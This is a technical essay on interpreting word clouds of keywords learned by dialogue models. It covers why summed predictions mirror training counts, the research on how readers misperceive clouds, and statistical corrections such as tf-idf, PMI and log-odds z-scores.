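The first part depends on the context vector φ_t, and therefore on the conversation. The second part, the bias b_v, is a number the layer adds to the score of v at every turn, regardless of the conversation. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities α_t(v).

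For a single training keyword w, the loss is

−log α_t(w) = −f_t(w) + log Σ_j exp(f_t(j))

A small increase in b_v raises the second term at the rate α_t(v). If w happens to be v, the increase also lowers the first term at the rate 1. The slope of the loss is therefore α_t(v) − 1 when w is v, and α_t(v) otherwise. Turn t has n_t keywords, and adding up their slopes gives n_t · α_t(v) minus the number of times v occurs among them. At the lowest point of the loss, the slope over all turns must be zero, which means

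Σ_t n_t · α_t(v) = C(v)

where C(v) is the number of times v occurs among the training keywords. If the left side were smaller than C(v), a larger b_v would lower the loss, and if it were greater, a smaller b_v would.

The reply generator does not use the keyword head, so b_v has no effect on the language-modelling loss. The keyword task's weight λ rescales the slope but does not change where it reaches zero.

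The sums equal the counts however well or badly W_v · φ_t, the part of the score that depends on the conversation, predicts the keywords, even if it is the same at every turn. A word cloud of summed predictions over the training corpus, with each turn weighted by n_t, therefore reproduces the counts of the training keywords. In Dey and Desarkar's model, those keywords came from the extraction program YAKE, so the researchers could have drawn the same cloud from YAKE's output before training anything.

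If the cloud leaves out the weights n_t, turns with few keywords count for somewhat more than they should, so the match is only approximate. The weights make no difference if every turn has the same number of keywords.

*On the Learning Property of Logistic and Softmax Losses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) derives a more general version of this equation for image classifiers, where every picture has one correct label. In its two-class example, one class is ten times as common as the other. If the classifier gives the common class an average probability of 0.98 on its own examples, the equation requires an average of 0.8 for the rare class. If the first figure is 0.92, the second must be 0.2, and the classifier gets most of the rare examples wrong. Over ten common examples and one rare one, the summed probability of the rare class is 10 × 0.02 + 0.8 = 1 for the good classifier and 10 × 0.08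 + 0.2 = 1 for the poor one, so both match the true count of one.

Li and colleagues checked the equation with simulated data. When one class has ten times as many examples as the other, the equation predicts that the model will give the wrong class ten times as much probability, on average, for rare-class examples as for common-class examples. Over 100 runs, the average ratio was 10.05 for logistic regression and 10.12 for a small neural network.

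### Three models with the same cloud

Imagine a corpus of 100 turns, 80 about food and 20 about taxis. Each turn has one keyword, either "food" or "taxi".

Given a conversation, Model A assigns the right keyword a probability very close to 1. Its reply generator uses the same information from the context vector, so it produces replies about food when the conversation is about food.

Model B ignores the conversation and gives "food" 0.8 and "taxi" 0.2 at every turn. Its keyword loss is the lowest possible for a model without access to the conversation.

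Model C has the same context vector and keyword head as Model A, but its reply generator does not use the information in that vector that distinguishes food from taxis. It might answer every turn with "I see, tell me more."

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed probabilities, "food" to "taxi" | 80 to 20 | 80 to 20 | 80 to 20 |
| Number of turns with each word on top | 80 to 20 | 100 to 0 | 80 to 20 |
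| Information between context and keyword | 0.72 bits | 0 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Reply changes if the keyword information changes | Yes | No | No |

All three have the same cloud of summed probabilities. A's total of 80 comes from 80 turns at probability 1, and B's comes from 100 turns at 0.8.

The third row measures how much the context reveals about the predicted keyword. Without the context, the uncertainty about the keyword is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits. The context removes all of that uncertainty for A and C and none of it for B, whose predictions are the same in every conversation.

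Counting only the top word at each turn separates A from B, because "taxi" disappears completely from B's cloud. The count is a useful warning sign, but it can exaggerate the domain mix. Li and colleagues' poor classifier gives the rare class an average probability of only 0.2 on examples of that class, so counting its top choices would show far too little of the rare class. Counting every word in a list of eight, like those Dey and Desarkar print, causes a different distortion. A model like B with a large vocabulary would produce the same eight words at every turn, so they would all be the same size in its cloud.

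A and C make identical keyword predictions at every turn, so no way of counting the keywords can distinguish them. They differ only in the reply generator, so finding the difference requires intervening on the context vector.

### When the match breaks down

The match is exact only if training continues until changing b_v no longer lowers the training loss. In practice, training usually stops a little earlier. Dey and Desarkar trained for at most 20 passes over the data, with early stopping, and kept the version with the lowest loss on separate validation conversations. For that version, the slope of the training loss with respect to b_v need not be exactly zero.

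The gap is probably small in a well-trained model. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved that even a model that isn't the best possible one predicts probabilities close to the observed frequencies, as long as no adjustment from a certain family of smooth functions, applied to its finished predictions, would lower the loss much. They consider this condition plausible for well-trained deep networks. Shifting the score of one word is a simple adjustment of a similar kind, so a keyword head that has trained for long enough should come close to the corpus counts.

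A model whose training stops far too early may still produce nearly the same cloud, because word frequencies are among the first things a language model learns. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (Meister et al., 2022) reports that after a few hundred updates, translation models output roughly the word frequencies of their training corpus, whatever the input. The four language models in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) also approached their corpus's word frequencies early in training and moved away from them later. At that early stage a model resembles B, and with more training it can come to resemble A while its summed predictions stay about the same. A keyword head on a pretrained model may pass through this stage quickly or skip it, because the context vector it receives is informative from the start.

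The derivation only requires that changing the final layer's bias would no longer lower the loss. The rest of the network can bring that about, even if the bias doesn't store the frequencies. The derivation is therefore consistent with a finding by Meister and colleagues that seems to conflict with it. In their models, the bias barely moved from its starting value, so other parameters must have stored the frequencies.

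Weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, changes the result if it applies to the bias. With a penalty of (μ/2) · b_v² for each word, the equation becomes

Σ_t n_t · α_t(v) = C(v) − μ · b_v

Words with a positive bias then receive slightly less than their count, and words with a negative bias slightly more. Common words tend to have higher biases, so the word sizes in the cloud become a little more even. A penalty on the other weights does not change the equation.

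Developers can also deliberately break the match by giving rare words more weight in the loss. When Li and colleagues weighted their two classes to cancel the imbalance, the predicted ratio was 1 instead of 10, and the simulations gave 1.00 and 1.01.

The equation also applies only to the training corpus. If the three toy models are run on a new set of 50 food turns and 50 taxi turns, the clouds of A and C change to 50 and 50, while B's remains at 80 and 20. A cloud over new text therefore reflects the new mix to the extent that the model uses the text, and the training mix to the extent that it doesn't. If the two corpora have the same mix, as random splits of one dataset roughly do, the three clouds again look the same.

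### Word frequencies in full language models

Language models that predict every word, not just keywords, also have average predictions close to the word frequencies in their training corpus. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, ran BERT and GPT-2 on 5,000 passages of web text and averaged each model's predictions over all positions. They compared this average with the corpus frequencies using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. It was 0.14 for all four sizes of GPT-2 and about 0.2 for both sizes of BERT.

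These models use context, since they could not write or complete sentences without it. An average close to the corpus frequencies is therefore not evidence for or against a model's use of the conversation.

Kobayashi and colleagues traced part of the match to a bias vector added shortly before the models' output. When they removed it, the divergence rose to 0.83 for the smallest GPT-2 but only to 0.17 for the two largest, so the larger models evidently store most of this information elsewhere. When they trained the smallest GPT-2 further on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the vector's correlation with word frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while its correlation with frequency in the original corpus fell only from 0.78 to 0.73. A dialogue model built on a general language model may likewise reflect the domain mix of both the original text and the conversations. A new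 keyword head learns its labels only from the conversations, but its input, the context vector, depends on both.

Averages cannot show how much a particular prediction depends on frequency. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, offer a way to measure this in recent models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They found that a single direction in the output layer encodes the word frequencies of the training corpus, which they estimated from a public collection of text. This lets them split each prediction into two factors:

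p(w | context) ∝ p_corpus(w)^r · L_context(w)

The exponent r measures how strongly the corpus frequencies affect the prediction. At r = 1 they count in full, at r = 0 they have no effect, and below 0 the model suppresses common words. For the prompt "we can find the", r was lower after "In the Louvre" than after "In this world", which gives much less information about what comes next. Across 200 encyclopedia passages, r started high and fell as the text went on. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the words, and it jumped back up when they switched to a different article halfway through. The exponent therefore depends on how informative the context is, not just on its length.

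A keyword head would probably behave similarly, although Liu and colleagues did not test one. A cloud combines turns that follow specific requests with those that follow vague small talk, and a reader cannot see how much each kind contributed.

Liu and colleagues also reduced r to 65% of its normal value in a small Llama model, which then made 14.3% fewer errors on school mathematics problems. In one problem about sharing cookies, the normal model did not count the host of the party. It gave the useful next word, "invited", a probability of 16%, but ranked a comma higher. With a smaller r, "invited" ranked first and the answer was right. All nine models in a wider test improved at their best setting, but the improvement was statistically significant for only two. These results mean that a copied frequency can affect what a model writes. A common word may influence the output even when nothing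 in the conversation makes it relevant, which is different from the model using the word as a cue.

### When the domain is a real cue

Model A's word cloud matches the training data's mix of domains exactly, yet every reply A gives depends on the domain. Such a match therefore does not show that a model ignores domains.

There are also good reasons to expect a booking system to use the domain. The systems that Wu and colleagues studied track 30 combinations of domain and detail, such as a hotel's star rating or an attraction's area. Before booking a taxi, the assistant has to ask for a departure or arrival time, which would make no sense for a museum. A model that could not tell these domains apart would give many useless replies. Developers who see a large "restaurant" in the cloud and conclude that their model relies on the restaurant domain may therefore be right. But the cloud should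 not make them more confident, because B and C would have produced the same cloud.

Frequency can also improve a model's skill. Meister and colleagues found that translation models generally give higher probabilities to the correct word when that word is common in the training data. A model trained on 3,813 conversations about restaurants and 1,654 about taxis has more examples from which to learn what matters in a restaurant booking. Some of the largest words in a cloud may therefore mark what the model does best, although they would be just as large if it had learned only the counts.

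A model can also use the domain and little else. Suppose the 80 food turns of the toy corpus are split into 40 with the keyword "curry" and 40 with "pizza". A model that recognises only the domain gives each of these words a probability of 0.5 at every food turn, and gives "taxi" a probability of 1 at every taxi turn. Summed over the corpus, its probabilities are 40, 40 and 20, the same as for a model that gets every keyword right. But its predictions carry 0.72 bits of information about the context, compared with 1.52 bits for the perfect model. The mixture formula literally describes how this model produces the cloud, since the model infers d from the conversation and then uses p(k | d).

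Recent work on language models suggests that such cases are realistic. *LatentLens* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines systems in which several copies of a language model work on a problem together. The copies, called agents, have roles such as planner and critic and exchange lists of numbers instead of text. To produce a message, an agent feeds its internal state back into itself for 20 steps.

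Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the subject of a question from these states. They used 191 difficult science questions from three domains (physics, chemistry and biology) and nine subdomains, such as organic chemistry and astrophysics. For each task, they compared the classifier's score with a baseline that saw only zeros. With all 20 states as input, the classifier kept 83% of the domain signal it found in the first state for a model with 4 billion parameters, and 59% for one with 8 billion. For subdomains, it kept 57% and 36%, respectively.

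The domain was thus easier to recover than finer information. The finer information was still present in the 20 states, since they include the first one, but a simple classifier may fail to find it with 20 times as many numbers and only 191 questions. The larger input does not fully explain the drop, however. When the agents wrote ordinary text, the subdomain score for the larger model's planner rose from 44 to 62 over the first 20 states, while in the numeric messages it fell from 47 to 23.

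If the context vector of a dialogue model also encodes domains more strongly than details, a keyword head would predict the right domain more reliably than the right dish or station. This is only an analogy, since the study involved no keyword heads or customer conversations.

Yang and colleagues point out that the classifiers measured what the messages encode, not what the receiving agent uses. Their other experiments suggest that the two can differ. Adding the messages to an otherwise identical system lowered average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 79.2% to 72.9% for the smaller model and from 81.6% to 64.2% for the larger one. Replacing the messages with zeros, which carry no information about the domain, gave 78.9% and 82.6%. Most of the larger model's loss came from a faulty step that converted its states into inputs, so the receiving agents may still have used some of the domain information.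 They also had the question itself and could work out its domain without any message.

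## What readers take from a word cloud

The counts behind a cloud of learned keywords already reflect the domain mix, and the drawing makes the differences between them look larger. Most programs make the height of the letters proportional to the count. A word that occurs twice as often is then twice as tall and twice as wide, so it covers four times the area. Longer words cover more area still. If a word w has n(w) letters of equal width and a count of c(w), its area is proportional to

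c(w)² · n(w)

In MultiWOZ, 2.3 times as many training conversations involve restaurants as taxis. If a word cloud made letter height proportional to these counts, each letter of "restaurant" would cover 5.3 times as much area as a letter of "taxi". Because "restaurant" has ten letters and "taxi" has four, the whole word would cover about 13 times as much, and it would cover 2.5 times as much even if the counts were equal. Some programs can make letter height proportional to the square root of the count instead, which would reduce the ratio from 13 to 5.8 but would not correct for word length.

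A word's position in a cloud usually means nothing, because the program puts each word wherever it fits, but it still affects what readers notice. Felix, Franconeri and Bertini (2017), in *Taking Word Clouds Apart*, review eye-tracking studies in which people scanned clouds instead of reading them word by word, and looked most at the top left. In their own search experiment, people took about 1.6 seconds longer to find a word at the bottom right than at the top left.

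Some readers also misunderstand the colours and type sizes in a word cloud. Hearst, Pedersen and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of Semantically Grouped Word Cloud Designs*, cite a survey of 4,306 users of Wordle, a website for making word clouds. Many thought the colours meant something, although Wordle assigns them arbitrarily. About half did not understand what the type size meant.

### How people judge the size of words

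People may not perceive "restaurant" as 13 times as large as "taxi", even if it covers 13 times the area. In *Lifting the Fog on Word Clouds*, Maurits, Boers and Knevel (2022) tested this with 234 people, mostly rheumatologists, academic lawyers and epidemiologists. Each person saw eight clouds of five Dutch words. The researchers gave the frequency of the middle word as 60 and asked for estimates of the other four. Half of the clouds made letter height proportional to frequency, and the rest used the area of the box around each word instead.

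For each person and cloud, the researchers fitted a line to the estimated and true frequencies. They used the base-10 logarithm of its slope as the error, so perfect estimates score 0. The average error was 0.08 for clouds scaled by height, meaning a slope about 20% too steep. Scaling by area was meant to correct a distortion, but it made the estimates much worse, with an average error of −0.46, or about a third of the correct slope.

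One cloud, whose words rose in frequency from 18 to 102 and in length from two letters to ten, suggests why. The longer words needed little extra height to fill their larger boxes, so by calculation the letters of the most frequent word were only about 6% taller than those of the least frequent. 142 people reported no difference in frequency, apparently because they judged the height of the letters and ignored the area.

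Word length had some effect. In the clouds scaled by height, the average slope was about 10% too steep when all words had five letters, and about 35% too steep when the more frequent words were also longer. Felix and colleagues review an earlier experiment that found only a very small effect, which appeared when two words differed in size by a single pixel. The area calculation therefore probably exaggerates how much a cloud misleads the average reader.

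Individual readers' estimates are less reliable than the average estimate. A substantial proportion of participants grossly over- or underestimated the frequencies, even though the test clouds were easier to read than most, with every word horizontal, ordered by size and set in capitals of equal width. Maurits and colleagues conclude that word clouds are "unsuitable for serious scientific communication", which is a strong conclusion given that they did not test any other kind of chart.

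### Tasks that clouds serve well and badly

Felix and colleagues compared word clouds with alternatives. They arranged keywords in rows, in columns or scattered as in a typical cloud, and showed each keyword's value by type size, colour intensity, a bar under the word or a circle next to it. Crowd workers then carried out four tasks.

| Task | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how much larger one marked word's value is than another's | 60 | Bars and circles gave more accurate answers than type size and colour, and scattered words did worst |
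| Find a given word among 50 | 60 | Type size and colour were about 1.2 seconds faster than bars and circles |
| Decide in 10 seconds which of four medical specialties 24 words describe | 150 | No clear difference |
| Look at 24 words for 30 seconds, then describe the patients' complaints from memory | 150 | No clear difference, and words without any sizes did at least as well |

A word cloud gives readers a reasonable general idea of what a text is about, though a plain list does this equally well. It is a poor way to compare word frequencies. Type size helps readers find a word mainly when the word is large, so it would be little help to a developer checking for a rare keyword such as "wheelchair".

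The complaints in the last task were about doctors' manners, mistakes, waiting times and money. The researchers varied at random which topic had the large words, and participants mentioned a topic more often when its words were large. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but because the assignment was random, word size probably caused the difference. Someone who looks briefly at the booking assistant's cloud may likewise remember restaurants and hotels but forget that the assistant also handles taxis.

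Hearst and colleagues tested how well people can identify several subjects in one word cloud. They wrote five clue words for each of 60 categories, such as "menu", "waiter", "dishes", "tablecloth" and "bill" for "restaurant". Each picture mixed the clues for five categories, and participants had 15 seconds to name as many categories as they could. Among 57 participants, scores were 1.37 points lower out of 5 with scattered clouds than with columns containing one category each.

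Adding color to a scattered cloud brought its score much closer to that of columns. In a second experiment with 53 participants, the average score was 1.54 for a black scattered cloud, 2.83 for the same cloud with one color per category, and 3.42 for colored columns. In a third experiment with 48 participants, a compact cloud that kept each category together averaged 3.32, close to the 3.45 for columns.

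The researchers also tracked the eyes of ten people. With columns, their gaze moved to another word of the same category about twice as often as to a word of a different category. With scattered clouds, they made only 0.24 moves within a category for every move between categories. This is close to the ratio of 0.2 expected if they had jumped between the 25 words at random, since each word has four others in its own category and 20 in the rest.

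Developers could apply this to learned keywords by giving each domain its own colour or column. Readers would then see much more easily which domains the large words come from. The benefit might be smaller than in the experiments, because Hearst and colleagues chose clear categories with little overlap, whereas keywords such as "book" or "cheap" can belong to several domains.

### Counting people instead of words

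A better layout leaves the counts as they are. ThemeClouds, the tool from *Word Clouds as Common Voices*, instead counts the people who raised each theme. The researchers tried it on 155 interviews in which 31 people discussed five webcam setups for psychiatric assessments. A large language model, Llama 3.3, first proposed 20 short phrases for each setup. It then read each interview and marked which of the phrases applied. The breadth of a theme c is

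b(c) = Σ_t y(t, c)

where y(t, c) is 1 if theme c is present in interview t and 0 if it isn't. Someone who complains twenty times about a distracting camera adds 1 to the total, the same as someone who mentions it once.

For one setup, the themes included "Not distracting" and "Easy to ignore", while the lists from two ordinary topic models were full of "like", "okay" and "um". *Word Clouds as Common Voices* reports that the themes matched the researchers' own notes, but acknowledges that this was not a controlled user study. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of counting people, because the researchers had told Llama to avoid filler and to prefer descriptive or technically relevant phrases. Its list would have looked better regardless of how they counted.

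The closest equivalent for dialogue keywords is to count conversations instead of turns, so that twelve mentions of "parking" in one long hotel conversation add only 1 to the word's count. In a corpus such as OpenAssistant Conversations, where a few contributors wrote much of the text, counting contributors instead would make sense. Neither change removes the effect of the domain mix, since a domain with more conversations or contributors still gets larger words.

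A further step would be to score each keyword by the number of domains in which it appears in, say, at least 5% of conversations. Without a threshold, a single stray mention would earn a point. This scoring would give large domains no advantage over small ones. But "restaurant" might score 1 or 2 out of 5, while "book" and "need" would score 5, so the cloud would mostly show general words and hide what is specific to each domain.

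A count of domains could also overrate a model that ignores the conversation, like Model B in the previous section. Its keywords would appear in every domain and get the highest possible score, the same as keywords that a model had found relevant in every domain.

### How people judge lists of learned words

Most research on how people read lists of learned words uses topic models, which find groups of related words in a collection of documents. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) introduced a test called word intrusion. The tester takes the five most probable words of a topic and adds an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another. People see the six words in random order and try to find the intruder. With "hotel", "room", "parking", "stars", "night" and "platform", most people would choose "platform". If the topic's own words have little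 in common, people have to guess.

Chang and colleagues found that topic models that better predict unseen text may produce less meaningful topics, so measuring how well a model fits the data can't replace asking people whether its topics are meaningful.

The test is expensive, so researchers often use an automatic coherence score instead, which is high when a topic's top words tend to occur near each other in a corpus. Researchers disagree about how closely these scores follow human judgement. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) describes the agreement as imperfect and inconsistent across earlier studies. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) reports that a 2014 study found strong agreement between word-intrusion results and people's direct ratings of coherence, so these two human measures seem to capture much the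 same thing.

Prouteau and colleagues ran their own test on 16,917 articles about the philosophy of science, using six kinds of topic model. Five philosophy students tried to find the intruder, the one word in a set of five that didn't belong to the topic, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The researchers chose intruders that were about as frequent in the corpus as the topic's own words, because the students might otherwise have recognised an intruder by its rarity. The same precaution would be useful in any test of learned keywords.

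The automatic coherence scores differed sharply from the students' results for two of the models. Top2Vec had the highest scores, from 0.72 to 0.80, but the students found its intruders only 69% of the time, the lowest rate of the six. BERTopic had the second-lowest scores, from 0.52 to 0.62, but the students found 90% of its intruders. Some intruders were harder to find because they were closer in meaning to the topic, but correcting for this did not change the order of the models. The researchers suggest that scores based on co-occurrence may work less well with specialised vocabulary. However, their confidence intervals were wide and the test covered only one field.

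Other automatic scores may do better. *Topics in the Haystack* (2023) proposes one that imitates the intruder test, and reports a correlation of up to 0.728 with the choices people made. This is higher than the correlations previously reported for coherence scores.

Five other students saw eight words and had to say whether they came from one topic or two. The researchers chose to mix topics that were close in meaning, and the students agreed much less than those in the intruder test (a kappa of 0.27 compared with 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement). Top2Vec came first in this task but last in the intruder test. Readers of a keyword cloud that combines several domains face a similar problem, with many more words and no indication of how many domains there are.

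### From a coherent list to a claim about the model

A list of keywords can be coherent without having any effect on a model's replies. Counting the words in MultiWOZ's hotel conversations could produce a list such as "hotel", "room", "parking" and "stars". If "platform" were added, people would easily spot it as an intruder, although no model had produced the list. The words belong together because hotels have rooms and parking, and people discuss them when booking. A keyword head that had learned only which words go with hotels would produce an equally coherent list. Models A and C would get the same score in any coherence test, although only A uses the keyword information in its replies.

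In the studies by Maurits, Felix and Hearst and their colleagues, readers misjudged proportions and overlooked small words. Participants answered questions about the frequencies, positions and subjects of words but were never asked to draw a conclusion about a model, so the studies don't measure how often a developer who sees a large "restaurant" wrongly concludes that the model relies on that word.

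The closest evidence comes from Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), who studied text classifiers in *FIND*. They trained small convolutional neural networks (CNNs) with 30 features each. For each feature, they drew a word cloud of the phrases from the training texts that activated it, with larger type for stronger activation. Ten crowd workers then said which class the cloud suggested, such as positive or negative restaurant reviews. The researchers compared these answers with the model weights that determine which class the feature actually supports.

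They ranked the features by how well the answers matched the weights, then switched off ten at a time. On restaurant reviews, the original models had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.732. The score fell to 0.676 without the ten best-matched features and rose slightly to 0.743 without the ten worst-matched. The clouds therefore contained useful information about these models. However, the ranking relied on the models' weights as well as the workers' answers, so this result doesn't show that people could have found the important features from the clouds alone.

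The method worked less well for the BiLSTM, a network that reads text in both directions. The network scored 0.799 originally, 0.798 without the best-matched features and 0.793 without the worst-matched ones. The researchers suspect that their clouds did not represent these features accurately. They also found that the features contained much redundant information, which would let the network do without many of them.

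In four further tasks with CNNs, the researchers counted the features for which most workers did not choose the class that the model used them for. The average was 6 out of 30 for clothing reviews, 11 for telling surgeons from nurses, 12 for abusive language and 14 for telling atheist from Christian texts. The workers were asked which class the words suited and could answer that it might be either, so these figures are not error rates for reading a model. In the tasks about occupations and abuse, they were also told to ignore words about gender. But for a fifth to almost half of the features, the weights would not have supported a reader's assumption that the model used the words as a person would.

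The atheism task shows that a model can depend on words that make little sense to a reader. Prominent words for the atheist class included the names "Keith", "Gregg" and "Schneider", which came from the newsgroup posts in the training data. When the researchers switched off the mismatched features, the score on similar posts fell from 0.853 to 0.828. On web pages from elsewhere, where those names didn't help, the score rose from 0.731 to 0.799.

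Some workers thought the phrases in one cloud from the restaurant reviews were positive, but the model was using the feature as evidence that a review was negative.

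## Correcting keyword counts for word frequency and domain

Developers can size each keyword in a word cloud by a score that compares its count with a reference, rather than by its raw count. The word "restaurant" then appears large only if it occurs more often than they would expect from the reference.

In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) tried a series of such scores on US senators' speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000, to find the words that best separated Democrats from Republicans. When they subtracted each word's share of all the words one party used from its share for the other party, "to" dominated the Democratic list and "the" dominated the Republican one.

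Monroe and colleagues argue that a stop-word list, the usual remedy, treats the wrong problem. "To" and "the" rank highest because they are frequent, and chance alone produces larger differences for frequent words. Once the function words are removed, other frequent words take their place. In the senators' speeches, one of these was "Senate", which looked Democratic only by chance. A stop-word list would also remove "her", which is meaningful in a debate about abortion. "Restaurant" in a cloud of booking keywords is a similar case to "Senate", since no stop-word list would include it and it may be large only because it is frequent.

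### Tf-idf

The oldest of these corrections, tf-idf, multiplies a word's count by a factor that shrinks as more documents contain the word. For keywords from N conversations, the score is

s(w) = tf(w) · ln(N / df(w))

where tf(w) is the count of w and df(w) is the number of conversations that contain it. A keyword that occurs in every conversation scores zero, because ln 1 = 0.

Suppose a model names each domain of a MultiWOZ training conversation exactly once, so that tf and df are equal. With tf-idf weighting, "restaurant" then scores 3,813 × ln(8,420 / 3,813) = 3,021 and "taxi" scores 2,692, which reduces the ratio between them from 2.3 to 1.1. But the largest word is now "train", with 3,098, although restaurants and hotels each come up in more conversations. The score is highest for a word that occurs in about 37% of conversations, as "train" does here, so its rank doesn't reflect how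 the model treats trains.

Tf-idf also works poorly when there are few documents, for example if developers treat each domain as a single document. Monroe and colleagues, who had reduced words to their stems, had two documents, one per party, so every word that both parties used scored zero. The highest-scoring words were ones that only one party had used, such as "bankruptci" and "infant". Without the logarithm, the scores had a correlation of 0.997 with the simple differences that had favoured "to" and "the". Kessler had the same problem with three categories of text about films in *Classy words*, a tutorial on such scores.

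*Common TF-IDF variants arise as key components in the test statistic* (2026) gives tf-idf a firmer statistical basis by deriving common versions of it from a test for burstiness, the tendency of a word to recur in documents where it has already appeared. A high score then suggests that a few conversations account for most of a word's occurrences. This is useful for searching conversations, but it doesn't compare the model with its data.

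### The ratio of two frequencies

A more direct correction divides a word's frequency among the model's keywords by its frequency in a reference:

r(w) = [y_M(w) / n_M] / [y_R(w) / n_R]

y_M(w) is the number of times w occurs among the model's n_M keywords, and y_R(w) and n_R are the corresponding counts for the reference. A ratio of 1 means the word is equally common in both.

*Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) used ratios of this kind to compare the words in two sets of conversations. The first set was 41,131 conversations from LIGHT, a fantasy role-playing game the researchers had built in which people talk to characters run by dialogue models. The second was an earlier set that paid crowd workers had written in the same fantasy setting.

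| More common in the game | Ratio | Less common in the game | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ur" | 93 | "week" | 1/2.1 |
| "smiles" | 12.9 | "peasant" | 1/2 |
| "stab" | 8.5 | "harvest" | 1/1.8 |
| "quest" | 5.4 | "villagers" | 1/1.7 |

These words might not be large in an ordinary word cloud of either set. The ratios show a real difference in style, and Shuster and colleagues conclude that players want more emotional and action-packed conversations than paid workers do.

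However, the mix of subjects could explain part of the difference. After each conversation, players could move to a new location or switch characters. If they spent less time in villages, "peasant" and "villagers" would become rarer even if people talked about villages the same way as before. Comparing conversations set in the same locations would separate the two explanations. The original comparison is also between two corpora, so it doesn't show what a model has learned from either.

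Ratios are unreliable for rare words, and infinite for words that never occur in the reference. The figure of 93 for "ur" may rest on only a few uses by the crowd workers, and Shuster and colleagues give no counts beside it. In the Senate speeches, the odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, higher than the 5.4 times for "babi", which seems more informative.

*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) limits the effects of word frequency and domain on its counts. It compares continuations written by language models and people for the same kind of prompt, with 100,000 prompts per language. For each word, it counts the continuations that contain the word within a window of 12 tokens, so repeats within a window add nothing. It then adds one half to every count to prevent infinite ratios, and gives a neutral score to any word with a model count below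 20.

Monroe and colleagues are sceptical of such cut-offs. A minimum count removes the most absurd results, but the words just above the minimum are still the most likely to have extreme ratios by chance. Monroe and colleagues cite a published list of the children's names that best indicate highly educated parents. A name had to occur at least ten times to qualify, and they suspect the top names occurred barely more often than that.

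### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares a word's frequency in one domain with its frequency overall:

PMI(w, d) = log₂ [ p(w | d) / p(w) ]

A score of 1 bit means w is twice as common in domain d as in the whole corpus. Unlike a raw count, PMI gives a low score to "book" if people use it equally in every domain.

But rare words again score too high. In the earlier corpus, 10% of the keywords come from conversations about trains. If "platform" occurs 200 times, 190 of them in train conversations, its PMI with the train domain is log₂(0.95 / 0.1) = 3.25 bits. If the misspelling "platfrom" occurs only once, in a train conversation, it scores log₂(1 / 0.1) = 3.32 bits and would be larger than "platform" in the cloud.

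PMI also overcorrects for the domain mix, favoring words from small domains. A word that occurs only in domain d scores log₂(1 / p(d)), however often it occurs. If restaurants supply 60% of the keywords and trains supply 10%, a word found only in restaurants scores 0.74 bits, while one found only in trains scores 3.32. A cloud of all the words sized by PMI would therefore make the smallest domains look the most important.

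### Log-odds with a prior

Monroe and colleagues' own proposal deals with rare words by calculating how uncertain each comparison is. It starts with the odds of a word, meaning its count divided by the count of all other words. The score is the difference between the logarithms of the odds in the two lists:

δ(w) = ln [ (y_M + α) / (n_M + α₀ − y_M − α) ] − ln [ (y_R + α) / (n_R + α₀ − y_R − α) ]

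The number α is a prior. It works like adding α imaginary occurrences of w to both lists before counting. Statisticians call this a Dirichlet prior. It is informative if α is larger for words that are common in some background text, and uninformative if α is the same small number for every word. The sum of α over all words is α₀.

The variance of the score is approximately

σ²(w) ≈ 1 / (y_M + α) + 1 / (y_R + α)

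so it is large for rare words. Dividing the score by its standard deviation gives

z(w) = δ(w) / σ(w)

A z-score far from zero means chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Researchers often use a threshold of 1.96, which chance alone would exceed in either direction about 5% of the time.

Suppose a booking assistant produces 10,000 keywords, and developers compare them with 10,000 reference keywords. "Restaurant" occurs 900 times in the model's list and 880 times in the reference, while "cheap" occurs 120 and 60 times. In a raw cloud, "restaurant" is by far the larger word. With a negligible prior, the calculation for "restaurant" is

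δ = ln(900 / 9,100) − ln(880 / 9,120) = 0.025

σ = √(1/900 + 1/880) = 0.047

z = 0.025 / 0.047 ≈ 0.5

and for "cheap" it is

δ = ln(120 / 9,880) − ln(60 / 9,940) = 0.699

σ = √(1/120 + 1/60) = 0.158

z = 0.699 / 0.158 ≈ 4.4

Chance could easily produce the 20 extra occurrences of "restaurant" but not the 60 extra occurrences of "cheap", so "cheap" would be the large word in a cloud of z-scores.

On the Senate speeches, z-scores with an uninformative prior highlighted words about the baby and the medical procedure for Republicans, and words about women and their right to choose for Democrats, but some function words were still too prominent. Monroe and colleagues then based the prior on word frequencies in Senate speeches across many topics. In the Republican top 20, "aliv", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessari" replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be".

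### What the prior does to a rare word

A stronger prior can make some rare words larger. Suppose the assistant produces "wheelchair" 12 times and the reference doesn't contain it. Suppose also that out of every 10,000 keywords in background text, 1 is "wheelchair", 60 are "cheap" and 880 are "restaurant". The table shows the z-scores for three sizes of prior.

| Size of the prior (α₀) | "restaurant" | "cheap" | "wheelchair" |
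|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible (α = 0.01 per word) | 0.5 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 imaginary keywords | 0.4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 imaginary keywords | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

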